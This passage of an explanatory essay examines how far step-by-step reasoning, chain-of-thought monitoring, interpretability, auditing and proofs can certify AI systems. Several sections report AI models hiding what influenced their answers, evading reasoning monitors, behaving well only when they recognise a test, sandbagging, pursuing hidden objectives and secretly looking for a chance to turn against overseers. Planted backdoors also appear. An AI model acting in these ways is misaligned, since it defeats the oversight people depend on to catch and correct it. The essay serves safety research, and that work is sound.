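Errors that occur together are therefore harmless here, but they make repeated checking less effective. Suppose the foundation puts each question to three copies of the network and takes the majority answer. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the risk for the whole program falls to about 0.6%. But suppose half of the errors are shared, so that on each question, something such as an oddly arranged budget table fools every copy in 0.5% of applications, and in the rest each copy errs independently 0.5%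 of the time. The majority is still wrong about 0.5% of the time on each question, so up to 10% of applications contain an error. Adding more copies would not remove the shared errors, because every copy would misread the same table.

### Amplification

Christiano's amplification uses a division into sub-questions to train a model. A person H answers questions with the help of several copies of the current model X. X learns to predict the answers of this team, the improved X replaces the old copies, and the cycle repeats. (In a version that *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes, the team also oversees the model as it changes.)

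Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tried this on five small computing problems. In one, a table maps each number from 1 to 64 to another number, and the model has to say where a given number ends up after up to 64 moves. At first X answers at random. H can look up a single move without help, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer a question about two moves by asking X about each move in turn. Once X has learned to answer those questions too, H can answer questions about four moves, and six doublings in all take the process from one move to 64.

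The model X learned the five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computing. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to divide up a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of answers. A short program played the part of H, the human expert, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment therefore doesn't show that people can divide up interesting real questions.

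The error rate may also grow from round to round. If X gets single moves wrong 1% of the time and later rounds pass those errors on without adding new ones, answers about 64 moves could be wrong up to 64% of the time.

A more basic problem for certification is that the division into sub-questions only produces training data, and the finished model answers without it. Christiano and colleagues expect that the procedure the model learns will generally not mirror the division. They count this as an advantage, because solving a problem as a whole can be much more efficient. Someone who reads every sub-question therefore understands how the training answers were produced, but not necessarily how the model the foundation would use reaches its own answers.

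### Finding the faulty step

Dai doubted that a system built from small steps could preserve what people know. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* gives the example of translation. A bilingual person can translate a sentence when she sees all of it, but she can't write down everything she knows about the two languages. If each worker in a tree sees only a fragment, much of that knowledge goes unused. Dai thought the same problem applied to being helpful and keeping the user in control, so the system might take every request too literally without detecting the error. Christiano accepted that the system would lose some abilities, but hoped it could regain them by learning from outside sources.

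Dai and William Saunders, who later worked on experiments of this kind, also discussed how such a system could learn from its mistakes. Suppose it mistranslates an ambiguous sentence. One large tree of sub-questions estimated how likely the first meaning was, another did the same for the second, and the wrong meaning was rated more likely. Someone would then have to work out which of the many workers should have answered differently. With ordinary translation software, a programmer could look at what each function returned, use her own sense of the language to spot the first odd result, and trace it back. Nobody in the tree sees enough of the sentence to do that.

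Saunders suggested working backwards from the correct translation:

1. Start at the top of the tree, where the right answer is now known.
2. For each sub-question, ask how its answer would have to change to make the top answer right.
3. Treat the changed answers as correct, and repeat the process one level down.

This resembles backpropagation, the usual way of working out how each weight in a neural network contributed to an error. Dai objected that the replies might have been fine and the worker who combined them might have made the mistake. Different changes could also fix the same answer. For example, if the system gave the first meaning 40% and the second 60%, someone could raise the first figure or lower the second, and no one could tell from the correct translation which figure was wrong.

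Saunders answered that one backward pass visits each step once, so it takes about as long as the original calculation. If several inputs might have caused an error, one could adjust all of them a little and try again, as backpropagation does. He acknowledged that this might be harder when the answers aren't numbers, because trying combinations of changes can take exponentially long.

Dai also asked about errors that every worker shares, such as a concept that linguists have wrong. Saunders agreed that asking again with different random choices wouldn't help. He doubted that the system could recover from such an error partway through a calculation without reinventing linguistics, but he thought it might recover if it received feedback that its final translation was wrong.

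Christiano would add the mistake to a store of experience and rely on whatever mechanism makes decisions from that store, rather than repair the tree this way. His goal was to make fewer errors than an ordinary trained system, not to trace each one to its source. That may be enough to build a useful system, but it gives up much of what makes readable steps attractive to a certifier.

### Heuristics with no visible structure

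Dai then asked about tasks that are easy to learn but hard to divide. A network can learn to predict a property of a molecule from past measurements. Reaching the same prediction through readable steps might require simulating the quantum mechanics, or even discovering it if the people involved didn't already know it.

Christiano replied that the system should look for whatever structure lets the ordinary network predict. He conceded that a heuristic may sometimes work without any structure that anyone can see. His example was a random circuit of 20 logic gates in a sealed box, where beyond some point people can only guess and check. A heuristic like that needs its own safety argument. He was most concerned about a heuristic that itself pursues goals, but he thought it would necessarily have some internal structure to find.

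A system of readable steps that performs as well as ordinary networks will probably include steps whose only justification is that they have worked so far. This would limit what amplification could contribute to white-box certification.

Alex Zhu, another participant in these discussions, raised the more worrying possibility that a trained model would use 99% of its computation to act as a cooperative system would and 1% to check whether it could now safely turn against its overseers. Zhu thought that 1% could stay hidden in so many ways that only a complete white-box understanding of the model would reveal it, and that current techniques could not provide one. He did not see how the outcome could be good if overseers inspected only the model's justifications for its behaviour.

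Christiano disagreed that the understanding had to be complete. Overseers could use the model's internals to help search for inputs that trigger the bad behaviour, or try to prove that the model behaves acceptably across whole ranges of inputs. They could also look inside the model for the computation that determines whether it turns against them. He argued that training keeps only what improves results on the training data, so a hidden plan would have to share some computation with the parts that produce good answers, and researchers could look for it there.

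Christiano is right that finding one dangerous computation doesn't require understanding everything else. But he was describing hopes rather than working methods, and his reply doesn't resolve Zhu's doubt about relying on justifications.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Factored cognition means solving a problem by splitting it into small tasks for people who each see only part of it. The research organisation Ought studied whether this works. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, considers workers who each have 15 minutes and describes two ways they can fail. Adding workers makes it more likely that one of them makes a mistake, and a single wrong reply can spoil the final answer. The whole calculation can also go wrong even when no step looks like a mistake to the person doing it.

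In an early experiment, Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument in pieces. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with sub-claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold, and an argument passed only if every step did.

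Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims, and 2,722 judgements. Without any argument, people guessed correctly for 20 of 51 claims. With two levels of argument and the most favourable settings, 10 of the 24 true claims passed, along with one false claim.

Those settings gave great weight to the most sceptical judges, and Ought chose them after seeing the data. Under a more ordinary rule, where a step passes if about three quarters of its judges rate it above 50%, only 60% of the claims that passed were true.

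The judges made some of the same errors. They tended to believe what they read, and their average estimate for most steps was above 50% even when the claim was false. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. Judges missed that the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its political statement. They overlooked missing evidence in eight of the false claims that passed. More judges of the same kind wouldn't have fixed this, though better training or simpler steps might have.

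### Rewarding each step

OpenAI researchers had more success in mathematics, where people can usually agree on whether a step is correct. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared two ways of training a reward model, a network that scores another model's work. Outcome supervision trains it on whether the final answer is right. Process supervision trains it on people's judgments of each step, and the researchers collected about 800,000 of these. Under process supervision, a solution's score is the product of the probabilities that its steps are correct, so a solution with 20 steps, each 99% likely to be correct, scores 82%.

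In tests of the reward models, a version of GPT-4 wrote many solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked one. With process supervision, the pick was right for 78.2% of 500 competition-style problems. On newer exam questions in mathematics and science, process supervision was considerably more accurate than taking the most common answer among 100 solutions (72.9% versus 61.3%). Outcome supervision reached 63.8%.

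Lightman and colleagues said it was unknown how far the result would extend beyond mathematics. People would not agree on whether a step such as "this charity is well run" is correct. The checker is also a learned model. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that such models are opaque and open to gaming, and proposes replacing the checker with programmed checks that each step returns the declared type of result. Such a check is reliable, but it might confirm only that a step returned a date, not that the date was right.

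Even a perfect check of the steps would not show whether they produced the answer. A student who copies an answer and then writes a correct derivation would get full marks.

### Whether models report what influenced them

Developers now train many language models to write a long chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. This text is faithful to the extent that it describes what produced the answer. Nobody has a full account of what produced the answer, so researchers deliberately introduce an influence and check whether it appears in the chain of thought.

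Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. They kept the cases in which a model switched to the suggested answer, and a second model judged whether the written reasoning attributed the switch to the cue. It did in 59% of cases for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, and in 7% for the corresponding model without that training.

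Results varied widely between cues. When a black square marked the suggested answer, DeepSeek-R1 cited the square as an influence 25% of the time. When a user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", every model cited the reply as an influence at a near-zero rate. Some answers that changed without such an acknowledgment may not have been influenced by the cue, because models changed 1–5% of their answers for no particular reason, while the cues typically changed 10–30%.

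Chua and Evans suspect that ordinary training discourages models from admitting that a cue influenced their answer. DeepSeek-R1's training mostly rewarded correct final answers, regardless of the reasoning. Developers of other models have often used reward models that also score the reasoning, and these may favour a confident derivation over "the professor chose D, so I will too". When Chua and Evans had GPT-4o act as such a reward model, it strongly preferred responses that concealed the cue. They call this evidence indirect because they had no access to developers' actual reward models.

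In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a larger test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in all. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. For hints that appealed to consistency, the rate across models was only 35.5%.

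These percentages also depend on the scoring method. Three automatic methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and some of them hardly agreed on hints that appealed to someone's opinion. A keyword count found mentions of hints in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the gap could also arise because final answers are short. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will miss many of these mentions.

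### Reading the reasoning for signs of trouble

A monitor, usually another language model, reads a model's chain of thought and flags signs that the model intends to misbehave. The chain of thought doesn't have to be a complete record of the reasoning, as long as it reveals misbehaviour often enough. Researchers call this property monitorability.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, gives two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to reveal what it intends to do. One is that models tend to think aloud even when they don't have to. For example, models that exploit a flaw in a test have often stated the plan in their reasoning. Training could change this tendency.

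The other reason is that a model may be unable to do hard tasks without writing out some of its reasoning. In a transformer, information passes upwards through a fixed number of layers, and it can return to the lower layers only if the model writes a word and then reads it. A network with 100 layers can't carry out 1,000 operations that each depend on the last without writing something down. If serious harm requires long planning, part of the plan has to pass through the text.

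This is a stronger argument, but it shows only that the text contains information the model uses. People may not understand that information, or the text may include only the harmless part of the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that when a task doesn't require thinking aloud, harmless-looking reasoning is not strong evidence of safety. They also list ways developers could accidentally lose the ability to monitor a model's reasoning, such as rewarding short or pleasant-looking reasoning, or adopting designs that let the model do more reasoning without words.

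A later paper, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), studied how monitorability changes as models train on problems with checkable answers, and found that it was consistently lower on harder tasks. This can be true even if hard tasks force models to think aloud, because a model can write out much of the reasoning it needs and still leave out what a monitor is looking for. The result counts against assuming that monitors will work best where the stakes are highest.

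*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an easy way for developers to track two parts of monitorability, which is to have a language model grade the chain of thought for legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage is roughly whether the text contains everything needed to reach the answer. A chain of thought could score well on both and still be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the model actually reached its answer.

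Developers may also be able to train for monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that further training helped monitors predict safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks. The method penalises a model for changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought, which discourages it from giving words private meanings. This is encouraging, but to be useful for monitoring, the improvement would have to carry over to behaviour outside the benchmarks.

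### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model card shows that Astra is significantly less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

Astra's design may be part of the reason. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, sending information through the same layers repeatedly, and that part of its reasoning is therefore not in natural language. This weakens the argument that long reasoning has to pass through text, because repeating layers allows more dependent steps between one word and the next. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues criticised the first press report about the design for causing undue alarm.

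Forkast adds that a measure of controllability, roughly how well a model can shape its chain of thought when told to, rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra, and describes this as an improvement. A high figure is bad for monitoring, since a model with more control over its reasoning text can more easily keep things out of it.

OpenAI concluded that models like Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, based largely on tests in which researchers told the model to do so. The company found no sign that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so the risk may mostly concern tasks that need little reasoning. It also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. However, a model can behave better on average and still give people less warning when it misbehaves, and a certificate that relied on monitoring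 GPT-5.6 Sol would not apply to Astra.

### What readable steps can certify

Faithfulness matters a great deal when people want to know a model's real reasons, but not when the steps themselves establish the answer. If a model correctly adds up a budget in writing, the total is right even if the model got it some other way. But almost any grant application has weaknesses, so a network that rejects applicants because they come from obscure universities could usually give a true and relevant reason instead of the real one.

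Suppose the foundation reads the reasoning behind 1,000 decisions and never finds the applicant's university given as a reason. By the rule of three, the network mentions such an influence in at most 0.3% of decisions, with 95% confidence. If it mentions a real influence with probability a, the university influences at most

0.3% / a

of decisions. With the 59% that Chua and Evans measured for DeepSeek-R1 and the professor cue, the limit is about 0.5%. With the 7% of the other model, it is about 4.3%. If a may be close to zero, as with "Are you sure?", the clean record gives no useful limit.

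The foundation could estimate a by changing the university on some applications and checking whether the network's reasoning cites the university when the change affects the decision. But that experiment already shows how often the university matters, without anyone reading the reasoning. Readable reasoning is most valuable for influences that nobody thought to test, and a is unknown for those. The foundation learns something important, which it can then investigate, if an unexpected influence turns up in the text, but it learns much less if none does.

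A stronger certificate would have to show that a model can't do serious harm without revealing it in text. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) says developers would need to measure which dangerous things a model can do without writing anything down, and either keep its reasoning readable or train another model to translate it. The roadmap says that significant technical advances must come first, and Astra's design makes both tasks harder.

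Separate steps can provide a guarantee that doesn't depend on faithfulness. In the 20-step program, the engineers decide what data each network receives. If the network that checks the budget receives only the budget, the applicant's university can't affect its answer except through something in the budget. Anyone can confirm this from the code that passes data to the network, without understanding the network itself. This certifies something about how an opaque component reasons without comparing it with a group of humans, so it is another exception to the opaque-parts claim. A single model that writes 20 steps with access to the whole application offers no such guarantee.

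The restriction has the drawback that Dai described. A network given only the budget may reject high travel costs because its input doesn't include the fact that the clinics are on remote islands.

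## Experiments that look inside learned components

Withholding information from a network works only if the network can perform its task without it. If the foundation's network has to read whole applications, the engineers can't keep the applicant's university out of its input, so they need another way to find out whether the university affects its output. They already have every weight and activation. If they understood these well enough, the network would no longer be opaque, and the opaque-parts claim would no longer apply.

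Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. They can describe the internal steps that led to an answer, then use that description to predict behaviour they haven't yet observed or to prove a bound, such as a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs. A description may be plausible without predicting anything, and even many correct predictions don't prove a bound.

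Even the description of how large language models work is far from complete. When Anthropic's researchers introduced some of their own results in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, they wrote that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

### Tracing the steps behind one answer

A single neuron in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things, so reading neurons one at a time explains little. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore built a more readable stand-in for the model. Their method works as follows:

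1. Train a large set of "features" to reproduce what the model's neurons compute. Only a few features are active at once, and many of them correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas.
2. Run the model on one prompt and record the active features. Wherever they fail to reproduce the original computation, add an "error node" to make up the difference.
3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to the others and to the answer, and drop the weak contributions.
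4. Group features with related meanings and label the groups.

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps from one prompt to one answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) presents such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, drawn using 30 million features. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A shortcut that skipped Texas also contributed.

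The graph describes the stand-in, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by changing activations in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". According to *ADAG* (2026), which automates the grouping and labelling, researchers have found very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model.

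A medical example was closer to the kind of judgement people might want to certify. The prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in her upper right abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never mentioned the condition. With those features suppressed, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem, the other diagnosis it had represented. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) takes this as a case of the model using an understanding-like route rather than a superficial one. That seems fair for this patient, but for a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath, Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had weighed one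 diagnosis against another.

The researchers report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The published cases are the successful ones. A known gap is attention, the part of the network that moves information between words. The method copies attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. When the model had to give the opposite of "small", a crucial step worked by changing where attention went, so the graph couldn't show that step.

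An attribution graph also covers only one prompt. The foundation could use one to trace why its network rejected a particular applicant, but a thousand graphs would cover only a sample of a thousand applications.

### How the model adds

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. It used two routes at once. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used only the final digits, and a feature that works like an entry in an addition table turned "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into "the sum ends in 5". Combining the two results gave 95.

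When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had reached 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the graph showed a different one. According to the researchers, the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and separately learned its own way of adding because it gave correct answers.

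In the chain-of-thought experiments, researchers could detect an unfaithful explanation only if they had planted the influence it left out, whereas here nobody planted anything. For the foundation, a graph might similarly show that "good value for money", one of the network's stated reasons, did not affect the score, if the application is among the roughly one quarter for which the method works.

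The addition example also led to a successful prediction. The same "6 plus 9" feature was active in a list of academic references, just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. If the model uses the feature for addition there too, replacing it with the "9 plus 9" feature should make the year end in 8. When Lindsey and colleagues did this, the model's answer changed to 1998.

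Other predictions did less well. Claude 3.5 Haiku often chooses a rhyme before it writes the line that will end with it, and replacing the planned word in 25 poems made the line end with the new word 70% of the time. The graphs also suggested that features for unfamiliar names help make the model decline to answer, but activating them was not enough to make it decline a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan. Many interventions had an effect only when they were much stronger than the features' natural activity, so the labelled features are probably only part of each mechanism.

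### Words the model is ready to use

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces a different way of reading a model's internals. The method, called the Jacobian lens, lists the words that an internal state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarizes the paper.

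Let h be the model's internal state at some layer and word, and h′ its state in the last layer, at that word or a later one. The researchers calculated how a tiny change in h would change h′, and averaged over positions and a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h′/∂h

Multiplying a state by J and applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. Because of the averaging, a word scores highly if the state generally makes the model more likely to use it, even if the model never uses it in the current text.

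When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, it only counted. But as the count went on, the lens listed "halfway" and "done", along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". The paper argues that these words belong to a small "workspace" the model uses for flexible reasoning. With the workspace suppressed, the model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

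In safety tests, the lens sometimes listed "fake" or "fictional" even though the model had written nothing about being in a test. Removing those representations could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass any number of tests, which is a serious problem for black-box certificates. In another model, trained to write malicious code, the lens listed "secretly" and "trick".

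The researchers then trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and words such as "honest" appeared in the lens. Removing the new representations largely undid the improvement, which is good evidence that the lens finds something the model uses.

But a word's absence from the lens is much weaker evidence. The lens finds only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and most of the model's features lie outside the workspace. A network could also respond to the applicant's university automatically, the way it parses grammar, and the lens might then list nothing about universities.

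### Searching for hidden behaviour

The researchers in these studies chose what to look at, but an auditor has the harder job of finding a problem without knowing what it is. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden objective or behaviour, and other teams try to identify it.

In a 2025 game organised by researchers at Anthropic, four teams looked for a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the reward models that developers use for training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. This suggests that access helps a great deal, but one losing team is little evidence, and the training data may have helped more than the weights. In another game that year, black-box access was not enough to identify models that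 were sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests of ability.

Human auditors can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The models learned the behaviour either from example conversations or from documents describing it. Milder or stronger further training then taught them not to admit to it.

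In the baseline, the agent could only chat with the model. Each other set-up gave it one extra tool. The agent made 16 attempts per model and could list ten guesses each time, so the success rates are a lenient measure. In the baseline, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts.

The best tools were black-box. One has a second AI system write many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. It raised the success rate to 58.0%, and two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. Reading or changing the model's activations helped only with the easiest models, which had learned their faults from documents and had the milder training against admitting them. On these models, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they made the agent slightly worse on average. One white-box tool, which pushes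 activations toward honesty, lowered the overall rate to 22.3%, partly because the altered models admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

Some of the white-box failures came from the agent. For a model that cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results, one tool listed features about the format of programming competitions. This was a good clue, but the agent went on to ask generic questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far from the strongest model now available, so a better investigator might close some of the gap.

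The black-box results also need caution. Asking for plain text worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, perhaps because they reproduced parts of those documents. On the hardest models, those trained more strongly and on conversations, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A real model's faults might be even harder to find, since narrow training of this kind tends to leave traces that are easy to read.

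Even when a white-box tool helped, the agent relied on the model's outputs for confirmation. One hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. On an easy model, the agent found it in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, and in 15 with either of two black-box tools. With features about AI governance to guide it, the agent asked about specific laws until the bias showed, and succeeded in 8. So the description of the internals could be incomplete or slightly wrong and still help, because the agent could test any idea it drew from the description.

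### Proving that small changes don't matter

Finding a fault this way doesn't show that there are no others. A proof can rule out a whole class of failures, and the simplest proofs about networks cover small changes to a single input. Suppose the foundation's network would fund a project that requests $1 million. The foundation wants to know that it would still do so if the request were up to $100,000 higher or lower. Let x be the request in millions, and suppose a tiny network computes

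a = max(0, 2x − 1)

b = max(0, x − 0.2)

and funds the project if a − b is above 0. One can follow the whole range of x through the network at once. As x runs from 0.9 to 1.1, a runs from 0.8 to 1.2 and b from 0.7 to 0.9. So a − b is at least 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 and at most 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5. Since the lower limit is negative, the proof fails.

But the network would fund the project for every x in this range, because a − b equals x − 0.8, which is always between 0.1 and 0.3. The proof failed because it combined the lowest a with the highest b, which never occur for the same x. Better methods track how a and b both depend on x, but this takes more computing, so it is tempting to ignore such connections in a large network.

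This kind of verification, called robustness verification, doesn't require anyone to understand what the network has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) note in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* that such proofs tend to use only the network's architecture. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues also proved properties over wide ranges of inputs for small networks in a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. Those networks take only a few numbers as input, such as distance and speed, so people could write down what should happen in a given range.

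These proofs are further exceptions to the opaque-parts claim. The proof about small changes doesn't need a definition of the right answer, so it can hold for a network that wrongly funds a film festival and still does so when the application changes slightly. Shakhovska and colleagues add that a guarantee for a bounded change to an input doesn't cover gradual changes in the data after deployment. For example, next year's applications will differ from this year's by much more than a 10% change in a budget.

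### Using understanding to shorten a proof

Gross and colleagues used knowledge of a model's mechanism to prove guarantees about its accuracy over every possible input with little computation. They trained 151 very small transformers to pick out the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the models, without requiring any understanding of how it works. But a fifth number would raise the count to over a billion, and a language model has far too many possible inputs to list.

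Examining the trained models revealed a simple mechanism. The model attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is 1 smaller. If the numbers are 50, 30, 30 and 30, practically all the attention goes to 50. If they are 50, 49, 49 and 49, the 50 gets only about 53%, so close numbers are the difficult cases.

The first shortened proof uses the model's structure to cover many inputs with a few simpler ones. For the sequence 12, 50, 30, 7, the proof checks sequences that keep 50 as the largest number and 7 at the end but contain at most one other distinct number, such as 12, 50, 12, 7 and 30, 50, 30, 7. If the model is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original. Each simple sequence helps cover many originals.

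Even shorter proofs use the mechanism itself. They replace the table of attention scores with its strongest pattern, which is that larger numbers get more attention, and assume the worst case for the rest.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Check simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
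| Also use the attention pattern | About 2–4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |

(The figures for operations and unexplained values are rounded, and the accuracies are averages over the 151 models.) The second proof takes about four million times less computing than the first and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Moving from the second proof to the third reduces computing by much less and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by far more. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies and found throughout that shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees.

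A crude proof assumes the worst about each part of the model separately, even when those worst cases can't happen together. For example, one part may be at its worst when a certain number is 8, and another when the same number is 60. This mistake spoiled the proof about the grant request. In one group of short proofs, separating out what the parts share raised the average guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

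A wrong interpretation can't produce a false guarantee, because the argument holds for a model with any weights. If the attention pattern described the model poorly, the calculation would give a lower number. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents this as a way to grade explanations, because a better one gives a tighter bound from a shorter proof. This is a much stricter test than whether researchers find their own diagrams convincing.

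People can make a learned component transparent enough to prove things about it, at least when it is tiny and the right answer is precisely defined. The obstacle with larger models is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, the many small terms in real networks that follow no pattern anyone can find. These terms mostly cancel in practice, but a proof has to cover the case where they all have the same sign. For example, 10,000 terms of size 0.01 with random signs typically add up to a total of around 1 in size, but the worst case is 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, they had to allow for errors orders of magnitude larger than the real ones, which made the guarantee useless.

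### Estimating without samples

If the leftover terms behave like noise, researchers could treat them as random and accept an estimate instead of a proof. The Alignment Research Center has been developing this idea and hopes to build on it a method for estimating the risk of catastrophic failures. The newest results are in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). An MLP is a plain network in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function to every number in the result.

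Suppose a neuron computes max(0, z), where z follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Averaging its outputs over 10,000 random values of z gives an estimate of its mean output that is typically off by about 0.006. Solving the integral gives the exact mean, 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399, without any samples.

Wu and colleagues extend this to whole networks. Starting from a known distribution of inputs, they approximate the distribution of activations layer by layer. They track the averages, how the activations vary together, and further numbers that measure departures from a bell curve. Tracking more of these numbers takes more computation and, in sufficiently wide networks, gives a more accurate result.

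In networks with 256 neurons per layer and four hidden layers, the best versions had a squared error around 10 to 100 times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of computing. With two hidden layers, the error was around 1,000 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling, although the theory implies that they would again outperform sampling in wider networks.

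The results for rare events are the most relevant to safety. Using about as much compute as 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. By the rule of three, 5,695 samples without a failure could only have ruled out failure rates above about 1 in 1,900. If the method worked for trained models, people could estimate the chance of a disaster that had never occurred in testing, and could even train a model to make that disaster less likely.

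The method doesn't work for trained models yet. The networks it covers have random weights, and its guarantees are averages over such networks, whereas training selects weights for a purpose. Wu and colleagues expect that extending the method would require the training history, to separate the structure training created from the randomness that remains. The method also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, which exists for board games and simulated physics but not for grant applications. Someone must also define the disaster precisely enough to calculate its probability.

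Wu and colleagues conjecture that estimates based on a network's structure and training history can always be at least as good as estimates from sampling. If so, one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. They call the conjecture bold, and results on random networks are weak evidence for it.

### The part nobody has explained

All of these methods leave something unexplained, and a failure could be in that part. An attribution graph has error nodes, the Jacobian lens misses whatever lies outside the workspace, and a short proof still leaves thousands of values unexplained. Zhu worries about a model that uses 1% of its computation to look for a chance to turn against its overseers, since an explanation of the other 99% might look excellent. Ordinary tests may also miss the problem because, by the separation theorem, a compromised network can match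 a sound one on every sampled output.

A proof allows for the worst case in the unexplained part, which is safe but soon makes the guarantee too weak to use. An estimate that treats that part as noise can be much more precise, but it would be badly wrong if someone had planted a flaw there or training had favoured one. Cryptographers have shown that, for some simple types of network, someone can plant a flaw that nobody can feasibly detect, even with access to all the weights.

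The best reply to the objection is that partial knowledge of a network still reduces how much people have to test. A machine that tried 1,000 phrases a second would need about three billion years to try all 10²⁰ possible five-word triggers. Suppose features inside the network suggested that every word in a trigger must come from a list of 50 words about shipping. Only about 312 million phrases would remain, and the same machine could try them all in under four days, even if the rest of the network were unexplained.

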